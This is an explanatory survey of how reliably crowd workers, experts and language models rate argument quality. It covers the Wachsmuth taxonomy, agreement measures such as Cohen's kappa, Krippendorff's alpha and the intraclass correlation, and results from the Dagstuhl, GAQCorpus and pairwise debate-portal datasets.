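# How reliably people and language models judge the quality of arguments

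## What is judged, and how agreement is measured

Argument quality assessment means judging how good an argument is, as teachers do when they mark essays and debate judges do when they name a winner. For more than a decade, researchers in natural language processing (the branch of computer science that deals with text and speech) have collected large numbers of these judgments, at first to train software to grade arguments and more recently to test language models that already do. The person or model that assigns a label is usually called a rater or annotator. A rater may label one argument on its own, for example from 1 to 3 or with a yes or no (an absolute rating), or pick the better of two arguments (a pairwise comparison). The labels are of little use unless they capture the intended quality and another rater would have given similar ones.

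### What "better" can mean

In *Argumentation Quality Assessment*, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues reprint two posts from an online debate portal, both arguing that advancing the common good is better than personal pursuit. Argument A says that people who work for the common good can change the world, and it lists some who did, including Thomas Edison, George Washington and Martin Luther King Jr. Argument B, which is shorter, says that the common good is the better endeavour because it is better to give than to receive. They report that crowd workers found A more convincing, calling it more credible and better thought through.

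A is probably better reasoned than B, though not by much. A offers evidence, but it shows only that some people who served the common good became famous, and Edison, who ran companies and made money from his patents, would support the opposite case about as well. B offers no evidence, and its premise comes close to restating its conclusion. B might still be more persuasive to a religious audience, which could find its saying, one that many readers learned as children, more moving than A's list of names. Both posts are weak as contributions to a debate, because neither addresses the obvious objection that people who follow their own ends often benefit everyone else.

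In *The New Rhetoric* (1958), Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca asked whether a strong argument is one that persuades its audience or one that ought to. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) organizes definitions from logicians, rhetoricians and argumentation theorists into a taxonomy with three main dimensions, which are divided into eleven sub-dimensions. Cogency, the logical dimension, is whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion. Effectiveness, the rhetorical dimension, is whether the argument persuades its target audience or strengthens their existing agreement. Reasonableness, the dialectical dimension, is whether the argument helps to resolve the disagreement in a way the audience can accept.

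| Main dimension | Sub-dimension | What the rater checks |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency | Local acceptability | Is it rational to believe the premise? |
| | Local relevance | Does the premise count for or against the conclusion? |
| | Local sufficiency | Do the premises together give enough support? |
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Does the author come across as worth believing? |
| | Emotional appeal | Do the emotions it stirs make the audience more open? |
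| | Clarity | Is the language correct, unambiguous and no more complex than it must be? |
| | Appropriateness | Does the style fit the issue and support credibility and emotion? |
| | Arrangement | Do issue, arguments and conclusion come in the right order? |
| Reasonableness | Global acceptability | Does the audience accept these arguments, and the way the author puts them, as fit for the debate? |
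| | Global relevance | Does the argument help people reach a conclusion on the issue? |
| | Global sufficiency | Does it rebut the counterarguments one could expect? |

Overall quality is the fifteenth dimension, and raters judge it directly.

The taxonomy requires premises to be "acceptable", where formal logic would require them to be true, because in everyday disputes nobody can settle what is true before the argument starts. Global sufficiency covers only the objections that an author could anticipate, since the possible objections may be endless. "Local" refers to the inside of an argument and "global" to its place in a dispute. Wachsmuth and colleagues give the example of an argument against the death penalty: everyone, including murderers, has an inalienable right to life, and an execution violates it. The logic holds and the wording is clear, but a reader thinking of a particular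 murder case may still reject the premise or think that some other consideration matters more.

The dimensions overlap. In the taxonomy, cogency helps make an argument effective, and both help make it reasonable, so a rater asked to score only one will have trouble ignoring the others. When Wachsmuth and colleagues compared the reasons crowd workers gave with the theoretical dimensions, most reasons corresponded sensibly to a dimension. But the complaint that an argument was off topic was associated equally closely with local and global relevance (this evidence is thin, since only ten pairs of arguments received that complaint). The taxonomy is still used despite the overlap. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) applies its three main dimensions to judgments by language models, and *ArgBench* (2026), a collection of argumentation tasks for testing such models, gives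 the model the taxonomy's definitions along with the argument.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement between two raters is raw agreement, the share of items to which both gave the same label. Some of those matches happen by chance, and how many depends on the labels. Two raters who choose between "yes" and "no" by tossing coins will match half the time, and with three equally likely labels they will match a third of the time. Chance agreement is higher when one label is much more common than the others. Artstein describes a search for gene-renaming passages in a text of over 19,000 tokens (roughly, words), of which about 200 qualify. Two annotators who marked entirely different sets of 200 would still agree on about 98% of the tokens.

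Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, takes the lucky matches out:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if both raters kept their habits, such as how often each says "yes", but labeled the items without reading them. Kappa divides the agreement they reached beyond that level by the most they could have reached beyond it. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance-level agreement, and a negative value means the raters agree less often than expected by chance.

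Suppose two raters judge whether each of 100 arguments is convincing. Each says "yes" to 80, and they give the same answer on 70. This means that both say "yes" to 65 arguments, both say "no" to 5, and they disagree on 30, with each rater saying "yes" to 15 of those.

| | Rater 2: yes | Rater 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: yes | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| Rater 1: no | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

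Both would say "yes" by chance to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the arguments and "no" to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.06.

These raters have shown almost no common judgment, even though they agree on 70% of the arguments. Rater 2 says "no" to 15 of the 80 arguments that rater 1 found convincing (19%) and to 5 of the 20 that rater 1 did not (25%), so knowing one verdict barely helps in guessing the other. When both raters say "yes" equally often, kappa equals the gap between those two rates. This follows from a formula in Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, the standard survey of these measures. Even that small gap may be noise, since with 100 arguments the standard error of this kappa is about 0.11.

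The same raw agreement can yield a higher kappa when the labels split more evenly. In another example from Artstein and Poesio, two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. They also agree on 70, but their more even split lowers the agreement expected by chance to 54%, and kappa is about 0.35. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, give a starker example from veterinary medicine. Two examiners agreed on the left eyes of 53 out of 60 dogs (88%) and passed nearly all of them as fit for breeding, but kappa was 0.18. When the researchers simulated a dataset with the same seven disagreements but with the agreed cases split about evenly between "fit" and "unfit", kappa rose to 0.77.

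Some statisticians regard this as a paradox, and one proposed remedy in effect assumes that chance would spread the labels evenly. On that assumption, the two raters of the 100 arguments would score 0.40 instead of 0.06. Artstein and Poesio defend the low value. They argue that reliable raters can tell the categories apart, and that two raters who say "yes" to nearly everything will often agree even if they don't read the arguments. This seems right for argument quality, since the labels are meant to separate good arguments from bad ones. But kappas are hard to compare between datasets with different shares of good arguments, so Kowalska and colleagues suggest also reporting agreement for each category. In the worked example it is 81% for "yes" and 25% for "no", which shows that the raters seldom agree on which arguments are bad.

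### Near misses, missing ratings and panels

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between one fixed pair of raters who label every item, and it counts all disagreements equally. On a scale from 1 to 3, however, a 1 against a 3 is a larger disagreement than a 1 against a 2. Weighted kappa, which Cohen introduced in 1968, gives partial credit for near misses. A two-point gap counts twice as much as a one-point gap with linear weights, and four times as much with quadratic weights. The researcher chooses the weights, and this choice affects the result.

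Krippendorff's alpha, the work of the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average distance between labels that different raters gave to the same argument. Expected disagreement is the average distance between any two labels in the dataset, whichever arguments they belong to. When the two are equal, alpha is 0. Alpha works for any number of raters and allows missing labels, so it suits crowdsourcing, where few people rate every argument.

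The researcher also chooses how to measure "distance". *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through an example in which four observers rate twelve items from 1 to 5, with seven ratings missing. The same ratings give an alpha of 0.743 when the numbers are treated as names, so that all mismatches count equally, 0.815 when they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 when they are treated as evenly spaced quantities. An alpha is therefore hard to interpret when it is reported without its distance function.

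Alpha also defines chance agreement differently. Kappa calculates it from each rater's own distribution of labels, which discounts part of the disagreement that arises when one rater is more lenient than the other. Alpha pools all raters' labels and counts that disagreement in full. Artstein and Poesio's derivation shows that alpha is a close relative of Scott's pi, an older coefficient that pools labels in the same way. This contradicts *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a recent guide to agreement measures, which calls alpha and kappa equivalent for two raters with unordered labels and no missing ratings. The difference between them is usually small. Artstein and Poesio recommend pooled coefficients for testing whether a rating procedure would give the same results with other raters, because a difference in leniency is then a real failure to reproduce the results.

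Many researchers use the intraclass correlation to measure agreement on numerical scores. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. Applied to arguments, it is the share of the spread in scores that comes from real differences between the arguments, rather than from differences between raters or random error. Removing the best and worst arguments from the batch therefore lowers the coefficient, even if the raters score the rest exactly as before.

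The intraclass correlation has versions that can give very different numbers. The absolute-agreement version treats constant differences in raters' severity as error, and the consistency version ignores them. Liljequist and colleagues advise reporting both when such a bias is present. Researchers must also choose between the reliability of a single rater and that of the panel's average, which is higher because individual errors partly cancel. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* shows how much the choice of measure can matter. In this 2026 study, a panel from eight institutions scored work on axes such as plausibility and statistical validity. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.443, which is low, but the intraclass correlation for consistency of the averaged scores was 0.888, which is excellent by common standards. The two figures are compatible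 because alpha bears on whether one reviewer could stand in for another, while the intraclass correlation bears on whether the panel's averaged scores rank the work dependably.

### Same order, different level

Rank correlations such as Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau measure how similarly two raters order the items, regardless of the level of their scores. They range from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. If a strict rater scores four arguments 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, and a lenient rater scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, both correlations are 1, but the share of arguments given the same score by both raters is zero.

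| Measure | Value for the strict and lenient raters | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0% | Luck; the size of a disagreement |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 | The size of a disagreement; any third rater |
| Weighted kappa (quadratic) | 0.71 | Any third rater; part of a difference in leniency |
| Krippendorff's alpha (interval) | 0.71 | Which rater gave which label |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.77 | Whether the batch had a normal spread of quality |
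| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 | Constant differences in severity |
| Spearman's rank correlation | 1.00 | All differences in level |

Yes/no labels can hide a shared ranking in the same way. Two raters might rank 100 arguments identically, but one might say "yes" to the best 30 and the other to the best 80. They would agree on 50 of the 100 arguments, giving a kappa of 0.19 and an alpha of about zero, even though they differ only in where they draw the line. Real raters differ in severity too. One of the three experts who applied the 2017 taxonomy scored an argument about bottled water a point below both colleagues on several dimensions.

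Whether raters need to agree on the level of their scores, and not just the order, depends on what the scores are for. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, a psychological study of how people rate photographs, notes that consistent ordering is enough for picking out the highest and lowest items, but that selecting everything above a fixed score also requires agreement on level. A teacher choosing the five best essays for a prize therefore needs only consistent ordering, while an examiner with a pass mark needs both, and a high rank correlation would be poor grounds for trusting that examiner's verdicts.

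There is no agreed threshold for how high a coefficient must be. Many papers use the labels of Landis and Koch, who in 1977 called kappas above 0.4 "moderate" and above 0.6 "substantial". Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, points out that they devised the scale for human raters in behavioural science and that it has no special authority over AI evaluation. Computational linguists have more often followed a stricter rule from Krippendorff, under which 0.8 is good and values from 0.67 to 0.8 allow tentative conclusions. Krippendorff later called even 0.8 a fairly low standard. Artstein and Poesio concede that deciding what is adequate remains something of a black art. Some papers report no chance-corrected figure at all, including 26 of the 55 papers on evaluating AI agents that Caban surveyed.

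### Reliability and validity

Scores can be reliable without being valid. Reliability is how far a measurement repeats when the raters or the occasion change, and validity is how far it captures the quality it is supposed to capture. Suppose three raters score 200 arguments for cogency, and all unknowingly give longer texts higher marks. Their scores match closely, and match again when they repeat the exercise a month later. The scores are highly reliable, but they mostly measure word count, so a padded argument that makes one point three times will score higher than a short one with a decisive premise.

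The example has some basis in research. *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues, 2024) cites work on length as a questionable predictor of perceived quality, and mentions researchers who accounted for length when building a dataset.

No agreement coefficient can reveal a bias that all the raters share, because every coefficient compares raters only with each other. Artstein and Poesio note that two observers of the same event may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Adding more raters with the same bias makes the average more stable but not more accurate. Self-consistency, which is how often a language model gives the same label when asked the same question again, has the same limitation, since a model that always favours length will score very well on it. Detecting the bias takes evidence from outside the ratings.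 For instance, one could give the three raters arguments of equal length. If they then agree much less, their earlier agreement was about length.

Low agreement is harder to interpret. Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a precondition of validity because, if raters contradict each other, either some of them are wrong or the labels do not fit the material. James more cautiously notes that low agreement can reflect real ambiguity in the item. The correct interpretation seems to depend largely on the dimension being rated. When two raters disagree about whether a premise supports a conclusion, one of them has quite possibly made a mistake, but when they disagree about whether an argument is persuasive, each may be right about a different audience.

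## People rating one argument at a time

Wachsmuth and colleagues tested their taxonomy on real arguments in the 2017 paper that introduced it. The resulting corpus, Dagstuhl-15512, contains 320 short posts from debate portals, ten for each side of 16 issues, such as evolution versus creation. Crowd workers, students and language models have since rated the same posts. An earlier project had ranked the posts by how convincing crowd workers found them. For each side, the researchers took the five top-ranked posts and sampled five more from different levels of the ranking to get a mix of strong and weak arguments.

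### Three experts and fifteen scores

Seven of the paper's authors first rated 20 comments on all fifteen dimensions in a pilot. Krippendorff's alpha across all seven was no higher than 0.22 on any dimension. They discussed the results, refined the guidelines considerably, and cut the scale from four points to three because they had rarely used the lowest and highest scores. Three of them then rated the corpus from 1 (low) to 3 (high). *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024) says these three were selected for their agreement in the pilot, but the original paper says they were the ones available. Choosing raters because they agreed with each other would make the task look easier than it is.

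The agreement figures cover the 304 of 320 posts that all three experts accepted as arguments. For the two experts who agreed most, Wachsmuth and colleagues report alphas from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality. Their follow-up paper quotes almost the same range, also from these two experts, as the agreement between experts. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues recalculated alpha for all three experts and got 0.17 to 0.45. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) does the same for the three main dimensions and overall quality, and its results differ from Mirzakhmedova's by less than 0.02.

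The table shows both sets of expert figures. Its last two columns, from the crowd study described below, show how closely ten workers' ratings matched the experts' when either averaged or combined by a statistical method called MACE.

| Dimension | Closest two experts | All three experts | Crowd average and experts | Crowd MACE label and experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cogency | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
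| Local acceptability | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Local relevance | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Local sufficiency | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Effectiveness | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Credibility | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Emotional appeal | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Clarity | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Appropriateness | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Arrangement | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
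| Reasonableness | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Global acceptability | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Global relevance | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Global sufficiency | 0.27 | 0.17 | −0.17 | 0.19 |
| Overall quality | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Including the third expert lowers alpha on every dimension, by about 0.1 on average. The largest drop is for appropriateness, from 0.36 to 0.17. Alpha for three raters is roughly the average over the three possible pairs, so the other two pairs probably agreed on appropriateness only a little better than chance. The three-expert figures are the better guide to how far experts agree, because someone hiring three experts can't know in advance which two will agree most. Even the two-expert figures are well below 0.67, the minimum for tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's rule.

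Wachsmuth and colleagues argue that the corpus is still usable, because at least two of the three experts gave the same score to between 87.5% and 98% of the posts, depending on the dimension. But if three raters each picked one of the three scores at random, at least two would agree 78% of the time, because only six of the 27 possible combinations consist of three different scores. All three experts agreed on between 17% and 45% of the posts, compared with 11% for random scoring.

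### The same arguments, rated by a crowd

In their follow-up paper, Wachsmuth and colleagues had 102 crowd workers rate the 304 arguments on all fifteen dimensions. They offered ten cents a rating and collected ten ratings per argument. The crowd's average score agreed with the experts' average at an alpha above 0.40 on ten of the fifteen dimensions. Wachsmuth and colleagues concluded that the crowd does the task almost as well as the experts.

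That comparison favours the crowd, because the crowd figures compare two averages, which removes much of the individual error, while the expert range compares two individuals. When Romberg and colleagues compared individual crowd workers with each other, alpha was only 0.10 to 0.14 on the main dimensions and overall quality, against 0.31 to 0.44 for the experts. One crowd worker is therefore a poor substitute for one expert, even if the average of ten is much better.

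The crowd failed most clearly on global sufficiency, which asks whether the argument rebuts the objections one could expect. Alpha for the averages was −0.17, which is worse than chance. This is probably because the crowd's averages were higher than the experts' scores, which alpha counts as disagreement, and not because workers ranked the arguments in something like the reverse of the experts' order. Few of the posts rebut anything, and the experts' majority score was 3 for just one of the 304 and 1, the lowest possible score, for 231, so workers' mistakes on those 231 could only push the average up.

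The MACE results support this. MACE estimates how reliable each worker is and uses this to infer one label per argument, so a few careless high scores affect the label less. On global sufficiency it raised alpha to 0.19. MACE also did at least as well as averaging on cogency, local sufficiency, effectiveness, reasonableness and overall quality. Together with global sufficiency, these are the six dimensions on which the experts' majority score was most often 1. Averaging did better on the other nine. Still, an alpha of 0.19 is low, and the workers seem to have found global sufficiency difficult to judge. They chose "cannot judge" for about 4% of all ratings, most often on global sufficiency, while the experts chose it once in more than 14,000 ratings.

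Wachsmuth and colleagues also split the ten ratings of each argument into two groups of five. Averages from one group agreed with the experts at 0.38 on cogency, 0.27 on effectiveness and 0.42 on reasonableness. For the other group, agreement was 0.05, −0.06 and 0.09. Combining the ratings with MACE narrowed these gaps but didn't close them. The researchers infer that five ratings are too few and that ten might be enough, since the better group agreed with the experts about as well as all ten ratings together. The first conclusion seems right, but the second has little support, because they had only one set of ten and would need another to check whether ten ratings give stable results.

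### Other texts and simpler questions

People made simpler judgments in two larger datasets. Swanson, Ecker and Walker (2015), in *Argument Mining*, took 5,374 sentences from online debates about gun control, gay marriage, the death penalty and evolution. Seven crowd workers rated each sentence on a slider from 0 (hard to interpret) to 1 (easy to interpret). The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.35 for evolution to 0.46 for gay marriage and averaged about 0.42.

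Despite the label "argument quality", this is a different kind of judgment from the ones in the Dagstuhl corpus, because the slider measures something close to clarity. "We didn't evolve from apes" scored 0.97, although it gives no reason for the claim. The batch also included remarks such as "Sorry but you fail again", which scored 0, and raters agree more easily on such obvious cases. Swanson and colleagues also discarded the ratings of every worker whose average correlation with the others was not positive, which can only have raised agreement.

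The Grammarly Argument Quality Corpus (GAQCorpus), described in *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (Lauscher, Ng and colleagues, 2020), follows the taxonomy more closely. It contains 2,100 debate posts, 2,085 answers from a question-and-answer forum and 1,100 restaurant reviews, for a total of 5,285 English texts. Most are 70 to 200 words long. In the reviews, the star rating serves as the claim and the text as its support. Ten crowd workers rated some of the texts, one to three linguists rated others, and both groups rated 1,138.

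In *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment*, Ng, Lauscher and colleagues (2020) simplified the task over 14 pilots with four linguists. Raters give four scores, each from 1 to 5, instead of fifteen. The eleven sub-dimensions became questions that raters are meant to consider but not answer, such as whether the author is qualified to make the argument. The linguists said the simplified version took less time and effort.

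Ng and colleagues tested the new design by having a new crowd rate 200 of the Dagstuhl arguments. They used the old three-point scale to keep the comparison fair. The table compares the crowd's average ratings with the experts' scores.

| Crowd | Cogency | Effectiveness | Reasonableness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, fifteen scores | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 2020, four scores | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

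Ng and colleagues list the 2017 results as 0.27, 0.38, 0.13 and 0.43, which looks like a copying error, but the new crowd did better either way. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the simpler design, because different people did the rating. The 2017 split showed that two groups of workers with identical instructions can differ by this much, at least in groups of five.

The kind of text seems to matter at least as much as the instructions. In GAQCorpus, alpha between the crowd's and the linguists' averages was 0.42 to 0.53 for forum answers, 0.31 to 0.33 for reviews and only 0.11 to 0.21 for debate posts. The low agreement on debate posts is surprising because the Dagstuhl arguments are debate posts too. Ng and colleagues suggest that their posts are more complex. Another possible reason is that the Dagstuhl sample was built to include a range of quality, which makes good and bad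 arguments easier to tell apart. Length alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since *Let's discuss! Quality Dimensions and Annotated Datasets for Computational Argument Quality Assessment* (Ivanova, Huber and Niklaus, 2024) found some studies that report worse judgments of longer texts and others that report better ones.

### Expertise, training and simpler definitions

Romberg and colleagues calculated alpha for each group of raters without excluding anyone. Their GAQCorpus figures cover 538 arguments that both linguists and crowd workers rated.

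| Raters | Cogency | Effectiveness | Reasonableness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dagstuhl, experts | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Dagstuhl, students | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Dagstuhl, crowd | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| GAQCorpus, linguists | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| GAQCorpus, crowd | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Experts agree with one another more than lay people do in both datasets, but the difference is large only in the Dagstuhl corpus. The Dagstuhl experts had helped write the taxonomy and had argued over a pilot together, so their higher agreement may come more from a shared understanding of the definitions than from general expertise. The GAQCorpus linguists had advanced degrees, studied the guidelines and attended calibration meetings, yet they agreed on cogency hardly more than the crowd did.

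Training can fix some of the linguists' disagreements but not others. One post defended censorship on the grounds that, without it, people might challenge "Our Leader". Three linguists scored its effectiveness 1, 5 and 2. The one who gave it a 1 had not noticed any irony, and the one who gave it a 5 thought the irony strengthened the case. A better definition of effectiveness would not have helped much, because they were in effect rating different arguments. A one-line rule could settle their disagreement over how to score arguments about trivial topics, such as whether Batman is superior to Superman. Some linguists marked these arguments down because the topic was hardly worth discussing, while others gave extra credit for arguing seriously about it.

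Some evidence suggests that training can improve agreement between raters when it narrows the question. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), three raters learned to identify enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated part, in tweets. Their agreement (alpha) rose from 0.018 on the first practice set to 0.454 on the third. The raters had to write out the premises and conclusion of each argument, and the sharpest rise came after a new rule restricted the task to controversial content. Detecting enthymemes differs from judging quality, though, and the raters' later agreement was partly about a more limited task.

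The case for simpler definitions is weaker, since they don't seem to make individual raters agree much more. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues gave students plain-language versions of the Dagstuhl definitions. In the table above, which includes all the students, they agree much less than the experts. They appeared to agree about as well as the experts in the researchers' own analysis, which kept only the three ratings that agreed best when an argument had more than three. Asking a single yes/no question doesn't seem to help either. In *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019), crowd workers who were asked whether they would recommend an argument to a friend reached an average kappa of 0.12. Simpler instructions may still be worth having, since they save effort and may bring a crowd's average closer to the experts'.

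### Choosing raters who agree

Choosing the raters who agree most raises alpha even if they agree only by chance. In the Dagstuhl pilot, alpha for all seven raters was at most 0.22 on any dimension, but for the three who agreed most on each dimension it ranged from 0.23 for clarity to 0.60 for credibility. Seven people form 35 possible trios, and with only 20 comments some trios will agree well by accident. By a rough calculation, the best trio would typically have reached about 0.25 even if all seven had scored at random. The clarity figure is therefore no better than chance would produce. The credibility figure probably reflects some real agreement, but the three experts who went on to rate the full corpus reached only 0.23 on that dimension.

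Romberg and colleagues object to excluding raters for disagreeing with their peers, because it treats every unusual opinion as an error. They found the practice in three of the 103 datasets they reviewed. Breaking the task's rules is a better reason to exclude someone. Researchers on the enthymeme project dropped a rater for streaks of off-topic answers that broke the rules, which they could see without comparing the answers with anyone else's. When researchers do exclude people for low agreement, as Swanson and colleagues did, the agreement figure from before the exclusion is the one to look for.

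### The hardest dimensions

Global sufficiency is the only dimension at or near the bottom of every column in the first table. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the question itself. All three experts gave the same score on 44.7% of the posts, more than on any other dimension, but nearly all the posts scored low, so chance agreement was high too. Emotional appeal has a similar problem, since 235 of the 304 posts got a majority score of 2. A corpus with more rebuttals and more emotional arguments would test both dimensions more fairly. Appropriateness looks more like real disagreement, at least among the experts, who all gave the same score on only 17.4% of the posts.

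Wachsmuth and colleagues expected the rhetorical dimensions to be the most subjective, and the five rhetorical sub-dimensions do have low alphas in their corpus. But on the main dimensions, raters did not consistently agree more about an argument's logic (cogency) than about its persuasiveness (effectiveness). The Dagstuhl experts agreed slightly more on cogency, while the GAQCorpus linguists agreed less on it. Raters may not be distinguishing between the two. On the GAQCorpus debate posts, the crowd's average scores for the different dimensions correlated with each other at 0.83 to 0.96, which suggests that many workers based all four scores on one general impression.

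In most of these comparisons, overall quality is among the dimensions raters agree on most. Wachsmuth and colleagues take this as a sign that the taxonomy guides raters well, but raters may also agree because they respond to something simpler, such as length. In GAQCorpus, the correlation between a text's length and its overall score is between 0.37 and 0.42, depending on the type of text. Some of that correlation is probably legitimate, since longer arguments often contain more reasons, but it is impossible to tell how much from the ratings alone.

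## People choosing between two arguments

Raters who score arguments one at a time must each decide what a 1 or a 3 means, and they often decide differently. Choosing the better of two arguments requires no shared scale. A strict rater and a lenient one may give two arguments different scores but still agree on which is better. In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) trace the idea to psychologist Louis Thurstone, who argued in 1927 that people are better at comparing than at making absolute judgments. They add that questions remain about the rationale for using comparisons in education.

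A comparison shows which argument a person judged better, but not how much better or whether either was good. The number of possible pairs also grows much faster than the number of arguments. Thirty arguments form 435 pairs, and 300 form 44,850.

### Sixteen thousand pairs from debate portals

Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which argument is more convincing?*, had crowd workers compare posts from two debate portals, including the posts that Wachsmuth and colleagues later used for the Dagstuhl corpus. Habernal and Gurevych sampled 25 to 35 posts for each side of 16 debates and paired every post with every other post on the same side, making 16,927 pairs. They paired only posts on the same side to reduce the influence of workers' own opinions. Five workers judged each pair. They could choose either post as more convincing or call the two equally convincing, and they had to give a reason.

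In one pair, both posts argued for compulsory physical education. The first claimed, in sloppy English, that 112,000 people had died that year because of inactivity. The second said that some children, especially rich ones, understand nothing else. Four workers chose the first post, citing its statistic, its point about health or the harshness of the other post. The fifth called the pair a tie because neither post cited evidence. The first post is probably better, but the comparison alone can't show that few readers would call it good.

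Habernal and Gurevych did not report kappa or alpha because other researchers had disputed whether such measures suit crowdsourcing. Instead, in a pilot, they compared the label from the most reliable worker on each pair with the final label, and the two matched 93.5% of the time. *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality* (Gienapp, Stein and colleagues, 2020) cites this figure as a sign that crowd comparisons are reliable. This is weak evidence of reliability, because MACE both ranked the workers and gave the top-ranked ones the most influence on the final labels.

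The published counts allow a rougher but fairer estimate. The researchers dropped the 5% of pairs with the most uncertain labels. For the remaining 16,081 pairs, the final label matched an average of about 3.5 of the five votes (70%). If workers had picked among the three options at random, the most popular option would still have received about 56% of the votes on average.

Habernal and Gurevych also tested whether the judgments were transitive, meaning that if argument A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. If C beats A, the choices form a cycle, and no ranking can match all of them. For each side of a debate, the researchers added pairs to a network one at a time, starting with the labels they trusted most, and dropped any pair that would have closed a cycle. With ties excluded, they dropped about 35 of 400 pairs per side, or 9%. When they started with the labels they trusted least,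 they dropped 60, which suggests that many cycles come from careless or uncertain votes.

When they included ties, they had to drop 132 of about 503 pairs (26%). They conclude that people judge which argument is better more consistently than they judge whether two arguments are equal. Their procedure may exaggerate the difference, though, because it merged tied posts into one. If A is slightly better than B, and B is slightly better than C, workers could reasonably call both pairs ties and still prefer A to C, but the procedure would count that preference as an error.

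Gienapp and colleagues object that Habernal and Gurevych assumed a consistent order without prior evidence for one. The small share of dropped pairs is some evidence of a consistent order, but it doesn't show that workers ranked the posts by quality. A worker who always chose the longer post would never create a cycle. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (Toledo, Gretz and colleagues, 2019), a simple rule based on length matched the crowd's choice 76% of the time on the cleaned version of this dataset, which leaves out ties and cycles. Like the length correlations in GAQCorpus, this doesn't necessarily indicate a bias, but transitivity can't show whether the workers were biased.

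### The same arguments labeled both ways

Toledo and colleagues gathered 6,257 arguments of 8 to 36 words from debate club members and the public, on 11 subjects such as flu vaccination and autonomous cars. Crowd workers judged the same arguments both singly and in pairs. The score of a single argument, from 0 to 1, was the share of workers who answered "yes".

| | Single arguments | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
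| Question | Would you recommend that a friend use this argument as it stands in a speech? | Which argument would most people prefer? |
| Items labeled | 6,257 | About 14,000 |
| Average valid labels per item | 11.4 | 15.9 |
| Average kappa | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Repeat test | Two halves of one panel, at least 7 raters each | The full task again a few months later |
| Correlation between repeats | 0.53 | 0.81 |

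A kappa of 0.10 is close to chance agreement. If the winner was equally likely to be on either side, a kappa of 0.42 means two workers chose the same argument about 71% of the time. The low figure for single arguments probably doesn't mean workers were careless, since their kappa was 0.69 when they said which side each argument supported.

Toledo and colleagues found that 96.2% of the 892 triplets they could check were transitive. If each choice were a coin toss, 75% would be transitive on average.

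The comparisons also agree with each other more than they agree with the single scores. The argument with the higher score won 75% of the pairs, and 84.3% of the pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.5. If the wins by lower-scored arguments had been independent of each other, roughly 15% of the triplets would have contained cycles. Most of these wins therefore probably came from errors in the single scores, or from the difference between the two questions, rather than from erratic choices.

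### How much of the gap comes from the design

Toledo and colleagues wanted pairs with a likely winner, so they required the two scores to differ by at least 0.2. Such clear cases raise agreement. In *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions* (2024), workers compared machine-generated explanations in a trial of ten pairs. They agreed perfectly on the five pairs that differed greatly in length and detail, but alpha was only 0.55 on the five pairs of similar length. Agreement can be much lower on harder pairs. One group of law graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs.

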